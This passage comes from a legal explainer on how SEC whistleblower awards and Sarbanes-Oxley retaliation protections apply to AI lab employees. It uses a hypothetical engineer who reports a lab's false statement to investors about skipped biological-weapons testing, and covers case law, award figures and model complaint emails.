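The information must have led to a successful case. Justia's *Doe v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2022) summarises a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, that the SEC's rule allows only three ways to meet this condition. A tip can cause the SEC to open, reopen or widen an investigation. It can contribute significantly to an existing investigation. Or it can reach the SEC through the employer, if the employee also sends it to the SEC within 120 days of reporting it internally.

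Finally, the SEC must obtain more than $1 million in monetary sanctions, including penalties, surrendered gains and interest. If it does, the engineer can also claim a share of what other authorities, such as federal prosecutors, collect in a related case based on her information. The money they collect doesn't count towards the $1 million threshold.

### Officers, lawyers, auditors and compliance staff

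Companies rely on some employees to find and fix wrongdoing, and the SEC doesn't want to pay those people to bypass that work. Rule 21F-4(b) therefore excludes much of what they learn on the job:

- Lawyers generally can't use privileged communications or information from representing a client, unless the rules of their profession permit disclosure.
- Officers and directors can't use allegations that other people bring to them, or what they learn through the company's procedures for handling possible violations. An officer who discovers a fraud independently can still qualify.
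- Employees whose principal duties are compliance or internal audit can't use what they learn through that work. The same goes for staff of outside firms that a company hires for compliance, internal audit or an investigation into possible violations of law.
- Outside accountants can't use what they learn in an audit that securities law requires.

The restriction on lawyers is especially hard to avoid. Quimbee's *Doe v. Securities and Exchange Commission* describes a Florida in-house lawyer who learned that someone had taken money raised from investors, and told the SEC. His tip led to a case against his employer and some of its executives. The D.C. Circuit still upheld the decision to deny him a reward, because his disclosure was not meant to serve his client's interests, according to Law360's *D.C. Circuit* (2024).

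Officers, auditors and compliance staff can qualify for a reward under three exceptions. The first two apply if they reasonably believe that the SEC needs the information to prevent substantial injury to the finances or property of the company or its investors, or that the company is obstructing an investigation. The third applies once 120 days have passed since they told their supervisor, the audit committee, or the chief legal or compliance officer. If those people apparently already knew, the 120 days start when the employee received the information.

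The injury exception concerns financial injury, so an internal auditor who believes that a model could help terrorists kill thousands of people would have to argue that the deaths would also do serious financial damage to the company or its investors. That is probably true.

Most safety evaluators at an AI lab probably fall outside these exclusions. The engineer measures what models can do, which is technical work. The answer depends on her principal duties, not on whether her job title includes "safety". An employee who spends most of her week checking whether releases followed the lab's safety framework and reporting breaches is much closer to compliance or internal audit.

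That employee could argue that "compliance" means compliance with the law, and that her lab's framework is voluntary. The argument is reasonable, but it will weaken as laws such as California's SB 53 attach legal duties to safety frameworks. A senior executive who oversees safety may be an officer, and if so, she probably couldn't use a report that the engineer sent her.

The same question applies to outside evaluators. A firm that a lab hires to audit whether it kept its testing commitments would have more difficulty claiming an award than biologists hired to test a model, because the biologists are measuring the model, not the lab's compliance. No publicly known SEC decision has applied the exclusions to either group, so any answer has to come from the wording of the rule.

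### How much the SEC pays

If the SEC collects $50 million from the lab, the engineer receives 10 to 30 percent, or between $5 million and $15 million. If the lab's penalty is $225,000, she receives nothing, because the SEC has no authority to pay an award unless the sanctions exceed $1 million.

| Result of the case | Reward |
|---|---|
| The SEC orders and collects $50 million | $5 million to $15 million |
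| The SEC orders $50 million but collects only $8 million | $800,000 to $2.4 million |
| The SEC orders $50 million and collects nothing | Nothing, unless it collects later |
| The lab pays $700,000 and its chief executive $500,000 in the same case | $120,000 to $360,000, because the sanctions total $1.2 million |
| The lab pays exactly $1 million | Nothing, because sanctions must exceed $1 million |
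| The lab pays $225,000 | Nothing |

The outcome in the third row can happen. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a whistleblower who helped staff understand complicated transactions and identified key witnesses and documents. The SEC granted an award but paid nothing, because it had not yet collected any money.

If two engineers qualify for an award, they share the 10 to 30 percent. The SEC pays awards from a fund of monetary sanctions it has collected, so the money doesn't come from taxpayers or the defrauded investors.

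For smaller cases, the SEC presumes that it will pay the full 30 percent. This applies if it expects the maximum award to be no more than $5 million, which means collecting up to about $16.7 million, and if the whistleblower has done nothing that would normally reduce the award. If the SEC collected $12 million from the lab, the engineer could expect $3.6 million, although the SEC can pay less if she gave only limited help or if a maximum award would conflict with the programme's aims.

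In larger cases, the SEC weighs several factors when setting a reward. The most important is often the significance of the information. A tip that exposes an unknown fraud is worth more than one that fills in a detail. The SEC also pays more to people who explain technical evidence, identify witnesses or help during litigation. The engineer could be valuable here, since SEC lawyers can't be expected to know what a finished biological-weapons test looks like. The reward can also be higher if the whistleblower participated in the company's own reporting system, or if there is a strong law enforcement interest, for example because the violation is still harming investors.

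The SEC reduces awards for unreasonable delay, involvement in the misconduct, or interference with the company's reporting system. In fiscal year 2025, it cut eight awards for delay, four because the whistleblower had taken part in the wrongdoing or profited from it, and none for interference. If the engineer had drafted the false answer about testing that the lab gave investors, she might still receive an award, but probably a smaller one.

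### Telling the lab first

The engineer doesn't have to report internally before going to the SEC. If she does report internally first, she can keep her claim to a reward by going to the SEC within 120 days. Suppose she tells the lab's compliance officer on 3 March and sends the same information to the SEC by 1 July. The SEC will treat her information as if it had arrived on 3 March, which puts her ahead of a colleague who wrote to the agency in April. If the lab investigates her complaint and gives the SEC its findings, she can also get credit for facts the lab uncovered that she didn't know.

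An employee who reports only to her employer gets no such credit. In the D.C. Circuit's *Jane Doe v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), a woman complained internally about misconduct, her company passed the allegations to the government, and the SEC investigated and recovered a penalty. She sent her information to the SEC only after that. She argued that her complaint had started the process, but the court upheld the SEC's refusal to pay her because she had missed the 120-day deadline and given the agency nothing during its investigation.

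Her case was weaker on appeal because she had not raised two of her arguments before the SEC. One was that the rule unlawfully narrows what Congress meant by information that "led to" a successful case. The court did not decide that question, so another whistleblower could still raise it.

The 120-day periods can put a safety evaluator in a difficult position if her duties are close to compliance work. If the SEC sees her as an ordinary employee, she has to write to it within 120 days of reporting internally for her information to be treated as submitted on the earlier date. If it sees her as compliance staff, she may have to wait at least 120 days before her information can qualify for an award. While she waits, she doesn't have Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation.

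### Telling a journalist first

In September 2026 the D.C. Circuit upheld the SEC's denial of a whistleblower award to a man who had told a journalist about a possible foreign bribery scheme. Law360's *DC Circ. Upholds SEC Denial Of Whistleblower Award* reports that he did not give the SEC the same information until its investigation was well under way. *D.C. Circuit Sets Harmful Precedent for Media-First Whistleblowers* (Jones, 2026) reports that the journalist had helped bring the evidence to federal investigators. The court accepted that the man's disclosure had prompted the investigation, but ruled two to one that what he later sent the SEC had not contributed to the case.

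Jones, who is fighting her own whistleblower case in Florida, objects that many employees don't know the procedure. She says an SEC official urged the journalist to tell the man to file a complaint. Stephen Kohn, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, warned that the decision would discourage people from going to the media and so harm investigations. But the SEC can reasonably argue that a newspaper story may contain only part of what the source knows, while an employee who comes directly to the agency can supply documents and answer questions before a company hides evidence.

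In *John Doe v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (Judge Rogers, 2026), decided five months earlier, the same court considered a different problem for people who go to the press. The SEC had opened an investigation after reading news reports based on a whistleblower's disclosures. A congressional committee contacted him within days, and SEC staff did so in the following months. He cooperated with both, but filed Form TCR more than eleven months after the SEC first contacted him. The court held that his submission was not voluntary under the SEC's rule because the authorities had asked him first.

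The whistleblower argued that this violated the First Amendment by penalising him for speaking to the press. Rogers replied that the whistleblower had lost because he failed to tell the SEC in time. Nothing had stopped him from telling the agency first or at the same time as the press.

He did win on one point. The SEC can exempt people from its rules when this serves the public interest, and it had dismissed his request in a footnote. The court ordered the SEC to reconsider the request and explain its decision properly. In June the court refused to rehear the rest of his case, and in August he asked the Supreme Court for more time to appeal.

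The April ruling suggests that the engineer could tell a journalist and the SEC on the same day without losing her claim, but a dispute in the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Atlanta, shows that this might not be safe either. The National Whistleblower Center's *The Importance of NWC's Amicus Brief in Doe v. SEC* (2026) describes two people who published reports exposing misconduct before they filed the form. The SEC refused to pay them in September 2025. *National Whistleblower Center Advocates for Media-First Whistleblowers in the Eleventh Circuit* (Schmitt, 2026) reports that their supporters in court include Erika Cheung, a former Theranos employee who helped expose that company. SEC staff may start from the public report and never use the form, so sending the form before any article appears makes it much easier to show that the tip led to the case.

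### The programme's recent record

The SEC's financial year ends on 30 September. Its annual reports show large changes in what it has paid:

| Financial year | Total awards | People | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $255 million | 47 | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | About $60 million | 48 | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | About $158 million | 65 | $2.4 million |

A few very large awards skew these averages. The SEC paid its largest, $279 million, in May 2023. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* puts the total for that year at $600 million, so this one award made up almost half of it.

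The SEC rejected all 24 whistleblower claims it decided in the first three months of the 2026 financial year, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. In April, it awarded one person more than $50 million, nearly a third of the year's total. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip* (2026) reports that the company in that case had misled investors about the success of one of its units, which is the same broad type of fraud as a lab's false claim about its testing.

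The SEC had made awards to 25 people by 10 August, according to Wang (2026), *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*, so the other 40 awards came in the last weeks of the financial year. Smoak (2026), *SEC Continues Flood of Whistleblower Awards*, counts fourteen award orders between 22 and 30 September alone. Even so, Smoak (2026), *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, thinks the agency has become stingier with individual awards, although it still strongly supports the programme.

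Most people who apply for an award don't get one. In 2025, the SEC paid 48 people and refused 275, so about 15 percent succeeded. The odds for someone who sends a tip are much lower. The agency received about 27,000 tips that year, roughly 12,000 of them from two people. Everyone else sent about 15,000, or more than 300 for each award. The comparison is rough, because awards usually follow tips from years earlier, and many tips come from people with no inside knowledge. The engineer's chances would be better than one in 300 if her records clearly contradicted the slide.

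Advocates for whistleblowers worry that smaller payments will lead to fewer tips, but there is no sign of a drop yet. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in 2024, over 14,000 of them from the same two people. Tips from everyone else rose from about 11,000 that year to 15,000, while total awards fell by three-quarters. Potential whistleblowers may take years to notice a change in the programme, so tips could still fall.

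A more immediate concern is that the SEC is bringing fewer cases. It brought 348 enforcement actions in the 2026 financial year, including 235 new standalone cases (SEC, 2026). The total was 22 percent lower than a year earlier, according to Law360's *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions*. SEC leaders say they don't measure success by case counts or dollar amounts, and they see the year as a starting point, not the new normal, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026).

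But rewards depend on the SEC bringing cases and collecting money. The SEC obtained orders for $1.095 billion in 2026. Even if whistleblowers had prompted every case and the agency collected every dollar, their awards would total about $110 million to $330 million, excluding awards for related cases by other authorities. Most 2026 awards are for tips that led to earlier cases, so today's smaller caseload will affect awards in later years.

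Whether a tip leads to a case also depends on which cases the SEC chooses to pursue. In 2026 it formed a working group on fraud against retail investors. The lab in the example sold its shares to wealthy funds, which are less sympathetic victims. But the deal was worth $2 billion, and the SEC charged at least one individual in two-thirds of its standalone cases, so executives at the lab would have reason to worry about a credible tip.

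### Whether rewards suit AI safety

The evidence suggests but does not prove that rewards increase reporting. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined large US companies and found that employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often sue for a share of money owed to the government. In industries without that option, employees exposed only 14 percent. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

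In 2014, British financial regulators advised Parliament against paying whistleblowers, partly because they had found no evidence that the American rewards increased the number or quality of tips.

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, used interviews and news coverage to identify whistleblowers' motives in a random sample of 30 well-known cases between 1978 and 2020, from 15 industries. At least 87 percent of the whistleblowers seemed to have acted partly for moral reasons. Money played a part in only 27 percent of cases, although rewards were rarely available. Between 57 and 67 percent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation.

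The sample has serious limits, which Beri and Baker acknowledge. It is small and includes only people who succeeded in exposing wrongdoing, so it leaves out anyone who kept quiet because nobody would compensate them for a ruined career. The study therefore can't show how many more people a reward would have persuaded to report. Beri and Baker nevertheless recommend that an AI whistleblower programme pay a percentage of sanctions, perhaps the SEC's 10 to 30 percent.

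Money might even put off some AI employees who mainly want to prevent harm. *The Incentives Matrix* (2010), an experimental survey by Feldman and Lobel, found that rewards can be unnecessary or counterproductive when misconduct already provokes strong moral objections. An engineer might fear that her colleagues would think she had reported the lab to get rich. But if she has a mortgage and a family, a reward could make it possible to follow her conscience. The SEC's programme lets her report without claiming the money.

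Employees of AI labs also have to weigh a possible reward against the risk to their shares. Suppose the engineer holds $6 million of stock in the lab that she can't yet sell. Reporting to the SEC could reduce the stock's value, and she might forfeit some of it if she loses her job. If the SEC collected $10 million, even the maximum award of $3 million would be only half the value of her stock. The reward is a stronger incentive for a contractor or former employee who has no shares.

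Critics of rewards also fear a flood of weak tips. Two people did send 12,000 tips in a year, although they may not have been motivated by money. The SEC pays only for tips that lead to successful cases, and it can permanently bar people who repeatedly make frivolous award claims, as it did to five people in 2025. These measures limit payments for bad tips, but staff still have to read the tips.

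The most likely weak tip from an AI lab is a sincere disagreement about danger that the sender presents as fraud. The SEC would struggle to assess "My managers say this model is safe and I think it isn't", and under *Omnicare* the managers' honest opinion usually isn't fraud. A tip that compares a sentence in a presentation with a dated test record is much easier to check. The requirement of a false statement to investors therefore filters out many tips that the SEC would handle badly, but some of those could concern the most dangerous models.

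The most serious problem is that the reward depends on the size of the sanction, which may have little to do with the danger. Keurig's $1.5 million penalty over the recyclability of its coffee pods was large enough for an award of $150,000 to $450,000. A lab that skipped a biological-weapons test might pay less than $1 million if nobody was hurt and its investors had made money, in which case the engineer would receive nothing.

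A disaster would probably increase the sanction. Boeing and its chief executive paid $201 million after two crashes, enough for an award of $20.1 million to $60.3 million. An employee who cared only about money might therefore do better by waiting until a false safety claim had caused visible harm. The SEC can reduce awards for delay, which discourages waiting, as does the risk that a colleague will report first. Still, the most valuable tip for AI safety arrives before any accident, when the eventual sanction is likely to be smallest.

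Congress could design a reward for AI safety that avoided some of these problems, but copying the SEC's formula would not be enough. California's SB 53 caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation. Under the SEC's threshold of more than $1 million, a whistleblower who exposed a single violation would receive nothing, however dangerous it was. A minimum payment of a fixed amount for exposing a serious safety violation would solve this if the agency paying it had enough technical expertise to judge which violations were serious.

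## Sarbanes-Oxley protection for staff of public companies

An SEC reward can take years to arrive, and an employer can fire a whistleblower long before then. If she works for a public company, section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act lets her challenge the dismissal, even if she told nobody but her manager. Congress passed the Act in 2002 after the collapse of Enron, an energy company that had defrauded its shareholders. Employees who tried to report misconduct there had faced retaliation, and Enron's outside lawyers had advised that existing law generally did not forbid it, as Justice Ginsburg (2014) recounted in *Lawson v. FMR LLC*.

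### Public companies and their subsidiaries

Section 806, codified at 18 U.S.C. 1514A, covers companies that have securities registered under section 12 of the Exchange Act or must file reports under section 15(d). Most covered companies qualify by listing their shares on a US exchange, but a company that sells only registered bonds to the public can be covered too. So can an unlisted company with more than $10 million in assets and at least 2,000 shareholders of record, because it has to register its shares under section 12. Staff who received their shares as pay generally don't count towards the 2,000, so a large private lab can usually stay below that number.

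The statute, reproduced in the Labor Department's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, also covers any subsidiary or affiliate whose financial information appears in a public company's consolidated accounts. Google DeepMind is therefore covered through its parent, Alphabet. OpenAI is probably not covered through Microsoft's large stake in it, because Microsoft has treated OpenAI as an investment, not a subsidiary. A lawyer could argue that OpenAI is covered because Microsoft's accounts include some financial information about it, but a court would be more likely to require full consolidation.

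In *Garvey v. Administrative Review Board* (2022), the D.C. Circuit held that section 806 does not apply outside the United States. The claimant was a Morgan Stanley lawyer in Hong Kong. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so many of its researchers may be unable to use section 806, even though their employer belongs to a US public company.

### The main AI developers in December 2026

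Two large AI developers became public companies in 2026. SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February, raised about $75 billion and began trading on 12 June (Ruwitch, 2026, *It's SpaceX's first day on the stock market*). When Anthropic priced its shares at $83 each, it announced that the SEC had declared its registration statement effective on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026).

OpenAI is still private. On 8 June it said it had submitted a confidential S-1 but had not decided when to list (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). In November its president, Greg Brockman, said he believed it would be ready for an IPO in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). On 3 December he told staff to make near-term revenue their main measure of success as the company prepares to list (Constantin,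 2026, *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*).

| Developer | Status on 5 December 2026 | Does section 806 cover its US staff? |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, including Google DeepMind | Public since 2004 | Yes |
| Meta | Public since 2012 | Yes |
| Microsoft | Public since 1986 | Yes |
| SpaceX, including xAI | Public since June 2026 | Yes |
| Anthropic | Public since 18 November 2026 | Yes, since that date |
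| OpenAI | Private, with a confidential draft S-1 and plans to list in 2027 | No, except possibly as a contractor to a public company |

### Reports and dismissals before a company goes public

Section 806 normally covers a company selling shares to the public for the first time once its registration statement takes effect, because its duty to file reports under section 15(d) starts then. Filing an S-1 is not enough, because Congress left companies with pending registration statements out of section 806, although other parts of Sarbanes-Oxley apply to them.

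For 23 days after Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October, investors could read its S-1 but its staff did not yet have this protection. Staff may well spot mistakes in a registration statement during this period, when correcting them would help investors most. Suppose the lab in the example files an S-1 that repeats its false sentence about biological-weapons tests. If the engineer tells her manager and the lab fires her the day before the registration takes effect, she has no claim under section 806. She would have to rely on state law, or on Dodd-Frank if she had already written to the SEC.

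If she reports the problem before the registration takes effect and the lab fires her after it does, she can reasonably argue that she is covered. Section 806 forbids a public company to dismiss an employee "because of any lawful act" of reporting, and it does not require the company to have been public when she made the report. The lab would argue that her email was not a protected report when she sent it. No well-known appeals court decision settles the question. She could avoid the problem by repeating her complaint once the registration has taken effect, as long as the lab has not already decided to fire her.

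A dismissal before that date does not become unlawful when the company lists its shares. But Labor Department rules count former workers as employees, so if the lab later gave the engineer a damaging reference because of her report, she could argue that the reference was a new act of retaliation by a public company.

### Private contractors and *Lawson v. FMR*

Some employees of private companies are covered because their employer works for a public company. Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang, the whistleblowers in *Lawson*, worked for private companies that managed Fidelity's mutual funds. Lawson, a senior finance director, complained about accounting methods that she believed overstated the funds' expenses. Zang, a portfolio manager, complained about inaccuracies in a draft registration statement. The funds were public companies but had no employees, so anyone in a position to expose a fraud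 on their investors worked for another company.

Section 806 forbids any "officer, employee, contractor, subcontractor, or agent" of a public company to retaliate against "an employee". Fidelity's management companies argued that "an employee" meant only an employee of the public company. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by six votes to three. Ginsburg pointed out that contractors rarely have the power to punish another company's staff, so on Fidelity's reading the word "contractor" would mainly cover outsiders hired to fire people. She added that Enron's accountants, Arthur Andersen, had taken part in the fraud, and that Andersen employees who tried to expose it had also faced retaliation.

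The dissenting justices worried that the ruling would let a babysitter sue if her employer worked for a public company. The majority thought courts could prevent such results. Morgan Lewis' *SOX Protections for Employees of Public Companies’ Contractors and Subcontractors* (2014) describes two possible limits the majority mentioned. The contract might have to last for a significant time, and the whistleblowing might have to relate to the contractor's work for the public company. The Court did not adopt either limit because it considered Lawson and Zang's case a "mainstream application" of the law, according to SCOTUSblog.

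A private AI lab may have hundreds of public companies as customers. Suppose the lab in the example sells a public bank access to its models under a three-year contract, and the engineer reports that the lab lied to its own investors about testing. The contract is long enough, but the lie has nothing to do with the bank's shareholders. Knott, in *Supreme Court Allows Employees of Private Contractors to Bring Sarbanes-Oxley Whistleblower Retaliation*, notes that the justices left this kind of case open. A federal court in Pennsylvania took a narrow view later in 2014, in *Gibney v. Evolution Marketing Research*. A man had said that his private employer overcharged Merck, a public drug company, and the court dismissed his claim because he was not reporting a fraud on Merck's shareholders. The engineer would probably lose for a similar reason.

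The engineer would have a much better case if the lie reached the shareholders of a public partner. Suppose a listed cloud company sells the lab's models and tells its own shareholders that every model has completed biological-weapons tests, relying on a certificate from the lab that she knows is false. Her report would then concern both the lab's work for a public company and a false statement to that company's investors. It would not matter if the cloud company believed the certificate, since Ginsburg wanted the law to cover "even a scheme engineered entirely by the contractor". The lab could still argue that a supplier of models is not a "contractor" in the ordinary sense. That argument would be weaker for a lab that builds a custom system for its partner over several years than for one that sells the same service to everyone.

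*Lawson* is probably more useful to people who evaluate models for a living. If Alphabet or Anthropic hires a private firm to test a model over several months, the firm cannot legally fire one of its biologists for reporting that the developer is misleading investors about the results. Without *Lawson*, the law would cover a developer's own staff but not outside testers who had seen the same evidence.

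### Who must receive the report, and what it must be about

Section 806 protects an employee who gives information to any of three kinds of recipient:

- a federal regulatory or law enforcement agency
- a member or committee of Congress
- a supervisor, or someone else at the employer with authority to investigate or stop misconduct

A colleague without such authority does not count, and neither does a foreign regulator. It is uncertain whether the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models, would count. The center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which describes itself as a non-regulatory agency.

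The report must concern conduct that the employee reasonably believes is mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of an SEC rule, or a violation of another federal law against defrauding shareholders. Rule 10b-5 is an SEC rule, so lies to investors about testing are covered. Wire fraud, which means using electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money or property by deception, could also cover lies to customers, such as a false system card that a public AI company emails to a hospital to win a contract. In *Lockheed Martin v. Administrative Review Board* (2013), the federal appeals court in Denver held that reports of mail or wire fraud qualify even if the fraud was not aimed at shareholders. Some trial courts have disagreed, so an employee who can also point to a false statement to investors is more likely to be protected.

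As under Dodd-Frank, an employee does not have to prove that anyone committed fraud. She must sincerely believe that the conduct was a violation, and a reasonable person with the same training, experience and knowledge of the facts must have been able to believe it too. An engineer who has never studied securities law therefore gets more latitude than a company lawyer.

Under a 2006 ruling by the Labor Department's Administrative Review Board, which hears appeals in these cases, a complaint had to relate "definitively and specifically" to one of the listed violations. The Board abandoned that test in 2011 in *Sylvester v. Parexel*, a case about two employees of a drug-trial company who had reported that colleagues were falsifying trial data. The looser standard suits AI safety staff much better, because they will often notice false test results before they know who has relied on them.

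The requirement that employees actually believe what they report could be a problem for people who turn to securities law because AI safety law offers them so little protection. An engineer can still qualify if her main motive is to prevent a biological attack. But if she texts a friend, "I don't really think investors were misled, I just need the legal protection," the lab's lawyers could use the message to defeat her claim.

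### The fire-safety designs in *Nielsen v. AECOM*

Christian Nielsen managed fire engineering at AECOM, a public engineering company, and had to make sure that his team's plans met fire-safety standards. According to his complaint, a subordinate let designs go out marked as approved without reviewing them. Nielsen raised this with managers in Dubai in March and June 2011. They held several meetings but did nothing. He then told other executives that he could not keep working there unless they dealt with the problem, and AECOM fired him on 23 June. An internal investigation found no wrongdoing and concluded that the dismissal was justified.

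Nielsen sued under section 806 and lost before trial. In *Nielsen v. AECOM Technology Corporation* (Livingston, 2014), the federal appeals court in New York agreed with the Labor Department that the "definitively and specifically" test was wrong, which helped whistleblowers in general. But Nielsen still had to show that a reasonable person in his position would have thought he was reporting one of the listed violations, and the court found that he had not.

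His complaint was that "a single employee failed properly to review fire safety designs", according to the ruling quoted in Constantine Cannon's *Second Circuit Clarifies Reach of Sarbanes-Oxley Whistleblower Retaliation Protections*. He had not alleged that the designs created a particular hazard, that the failure was common across the company, or that it would have serious consequences for AECOM and its shareholders. The court considered the matter trivial to shareholders.

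The facts are close to the engineer's. In both cases a company recorded a safety check as finished when it wasn't, and an employee whose job involved safety objected. Nielsen's complaint about false approvals may well have been justified, and it may have mattered a great deal to anyone inside those buildings. But section 806 protects reports of fraud rather than danger, and he did not connect the approvals to anything AECOM had told its investors.

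The Labor Department's Board had taken the new position that an employee's complaint need not even roughly match the legal elements of fraud, or concern anything material. Livingston also doubted this, and thought that a reasonable belief could not be "wholly untethered" from the listed laws. The federal appeals court for California had adopted the stricter 2006 test before the Board dropped it, so an employee of a California lab has a further reason to make a specific complaint.

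### Two versions of the engineer's complaint

Suppose that the lab goes public, repeats the false sentence in its prospectus, and then fires the engineer for an email to her manager. This version of the email would probably leave her without protection:

> I'm unhappy about how we handled the spring release. Tom marked the biological-weapons tests as complete while the outside biologists still had two weeks of work left. We should be more careful.

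Like Nielsen, she describes a single lapse by one colleague. She doesn't mention investors or explain why the lapse might matter to the business, so her manager could reasonably take the email as a complaint about work standards. A judge would have little reason to think she believed she was reporting fraud.

This version should be enough:

> Our prospectus says every model completes biological-weapons tests before release. That is false, because we released the spring model while the outside biologists still had two weeks of work left, and the release team knew. Investors are relying on that sentence, and we could lose major customers if the truth comes out. I believe we are misleading our shareholders.

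The underlying lapse is the same, but she has now identified a false statement to investors, the evidence against it and a reason investors would care. She has not cited Rule 10b-5, and she doesn't need to. She also doesn't need to know whether anyone meant to deceive investors, because an employee can reasonably suspect fraud before anyone has established intent.

A third version might warn that the model could help someone kill thousands of people and that the lab released it half-tested. It is harder to predict how a court would treat this version. It names the kind of specific hazard missing from Nielsen's complaint, and such a disaster would obviously hurt shareholders. But it does not accuse the lab of deceiving anyone, so the engineer would be relying on a judge to connect the hazard to deception. She could make that connection herself by adding a sentence about the prospectus.

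### Telling the press and *Tides v. Boeing*

Section 806 does not list journalists among the recipients of protected disclosures. Nicholas Tides and Matthew Neumann audited the computer system controls that Sarbanes-Oxley required at Boeing. They complained to managers that Boeing was pressing auditors to approve weak controls, and then spoke to a reporter at the *Seattle Post-Intelligencer*, which published an article about the problems in July 2007. Boeing fired both men for giving company information to the media without permission.

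In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the plaintiffs argued that section 806 protected their leak to the press because it covers an employee who "causes" information to reach the authorities, and members of Congress and federal investigators read newspapers. The federal appeals court for California rejected this argument. It reasoned that Congress would have had no reason to list particular recipients if a leak to the press qualified because an official might read the story. The court contrasted section 806 with the law protecting federal government employees, in which Congress used the much broader phrase "any disclosure".

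The decision does not remove protection for a report the employee made to her manager or the SEC before speaking to a journalist. If she did both and was then fired, the question would be why. A lab with a clear rule against leaks, and a record of firing people who broke it, could argue that it would have dismissed her for the newspaper story alone. That argument would be weaker if the lab had forgiven other employees who leaked flattering news about its products.

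### Proving why the employer acted: *Murray v. UBS*

An employee must show that her report was a contributing factor in the employer's decision to punish her, though it need not be the only or main one. If she succeeds, the employer can still win by showing with "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have done the same thing without the report.

Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS. SEC rules required him to certify that his reports reflected his own independent views. He told his supervisor that leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to slant the reports in their favour, and that this was unethical and illegal. His supervisor sympathised but told him not to alienate the traders. Soon afterwards, despite Murray's strong performance review, the supervisor recommended removing him from the payroll or moving him to a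 job that required no certification. UBS fired him in February 2012.

A jury found for Murray in 2017, but the federal appeals court in New York set the verdict aside because the judge had not told the jurors that Murray had to prove "retaliatory intent". In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that whistleblowers do not have to prove this. An employer breaks the law if it treats an employee worse because of a protected report, even if it bears the employee no ill will. The Court gave the example of an employer who moves a whistleblower because it thinks he might be happier in a job without SEC reporting duties. Similarly, a lab that transferred the engineer out of biological testing "to take the pressure off her" after she complained could not defend the transfer by showing that it meant well.

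In February 2025, thirteen years after Murray's dismissal, the appeals court set aside his verdict again by two votes to one and ordered a new trial. The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was one that "tended to affect in any way" UBS's decision. The majority thought this wording might have allowed jurors to find for Murray because complaints like his tend to get people fired, even if his own complaint had played no part. The engineer would therefore need evidence about her own case. An email in which her manager discusses her complaint and her future together would be very useful, as would a good performance review shortly before her report and a bad one shortly after it.

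### From the Labor Department to court

A fired employee must file a complaint with the Labor Department within 180 days of the violation, or of learning about it. If the lab told the engineer on 1 March 2027 that it was firing her, she would have until 28 August to file. An internal appeal would not normally extend the deadline. Nielsen complained to several people at AECOM after his dismissal in June 2011 and filed with the department in December, the last month he could.

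The Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration investigates Sarbanes-Oxley retaliation claims. It can order the employer to reinstate the employee while the case continues, but courts have disagreed about whether they can enforce such an order. Either side can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge and then appeal to the Administrative Review Board.

The engineer can start again in federal court, with a jury if she wants one, if the department has not issued a final decision within 180 days of her complaint and she has not caused the delay in bad faith. If she filed on 1 June, she could move to court at the end of November. But if investigators rejected her complaint in August, she would have to object within 30 days. Otherwise the rejection would become final, and she could not take the claim to court.

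An employee who wins is entitled to "all relief necessary to make the employee whole". This includes her old job with the seniority she would have had, back pay with interest, and compensation for other losses such as lawyers' and experts' fees. If the engineer earned $400,000 a year at the lab, immediately found another job at $250,000, and won after two years, her lost salary would come to $300,000 before interest. If $1.5 million of her shares would have vested during those two years, she could also ask for their value. For many AI employees, the lost shares would be worth much more than the lost salary. Section 806 does not provide punitive damages.

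In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), the law professor Richard Moberly examined the first three years of Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower cases and found that employees won only 3.6 percent of those that investigators decided and 6.5 percent of those that administrative law judges decided. Many lost because they had missed the deadline or because their employer was not covered. The figures are old and leave out settlements. Congress has since doubled the deadline from 90 days to 180 and made clear that subsidiaries are covered, and the Labor Department has dropped its strict test for complaints. But those changes would not help an employee who sends the first version of the engineer's email.

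Many technology companies' employment contracts require staff to take disputes to a private arbitrator, whose hearings are usually closed to the public. Since 2010, employers have been unable to enforce such an arbitration clause against a section 806 claim if the employee signed it before the dispute arose, and no employment contract can waive an employee's rights under the section. A publicly traded lab that fired an engineer for reporting that its test log did not match its prospectus could therefore have to explain the discrepancy to a jury in open court.

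## What protects staff of private AI labs

Section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley does not protect an engineer at a private lab unless the lab's work for a public company brings her under *Lawson*. Her main federal protection is section 21F(h) of the Exchange Act, which Dodd-Frank added in 2010. It offers more back pay than section 806 and much more time to sue, but it protects only people who have reported to the SEC, and many employees tell a manager first.

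### Does Dodd-Frank bind private employers?

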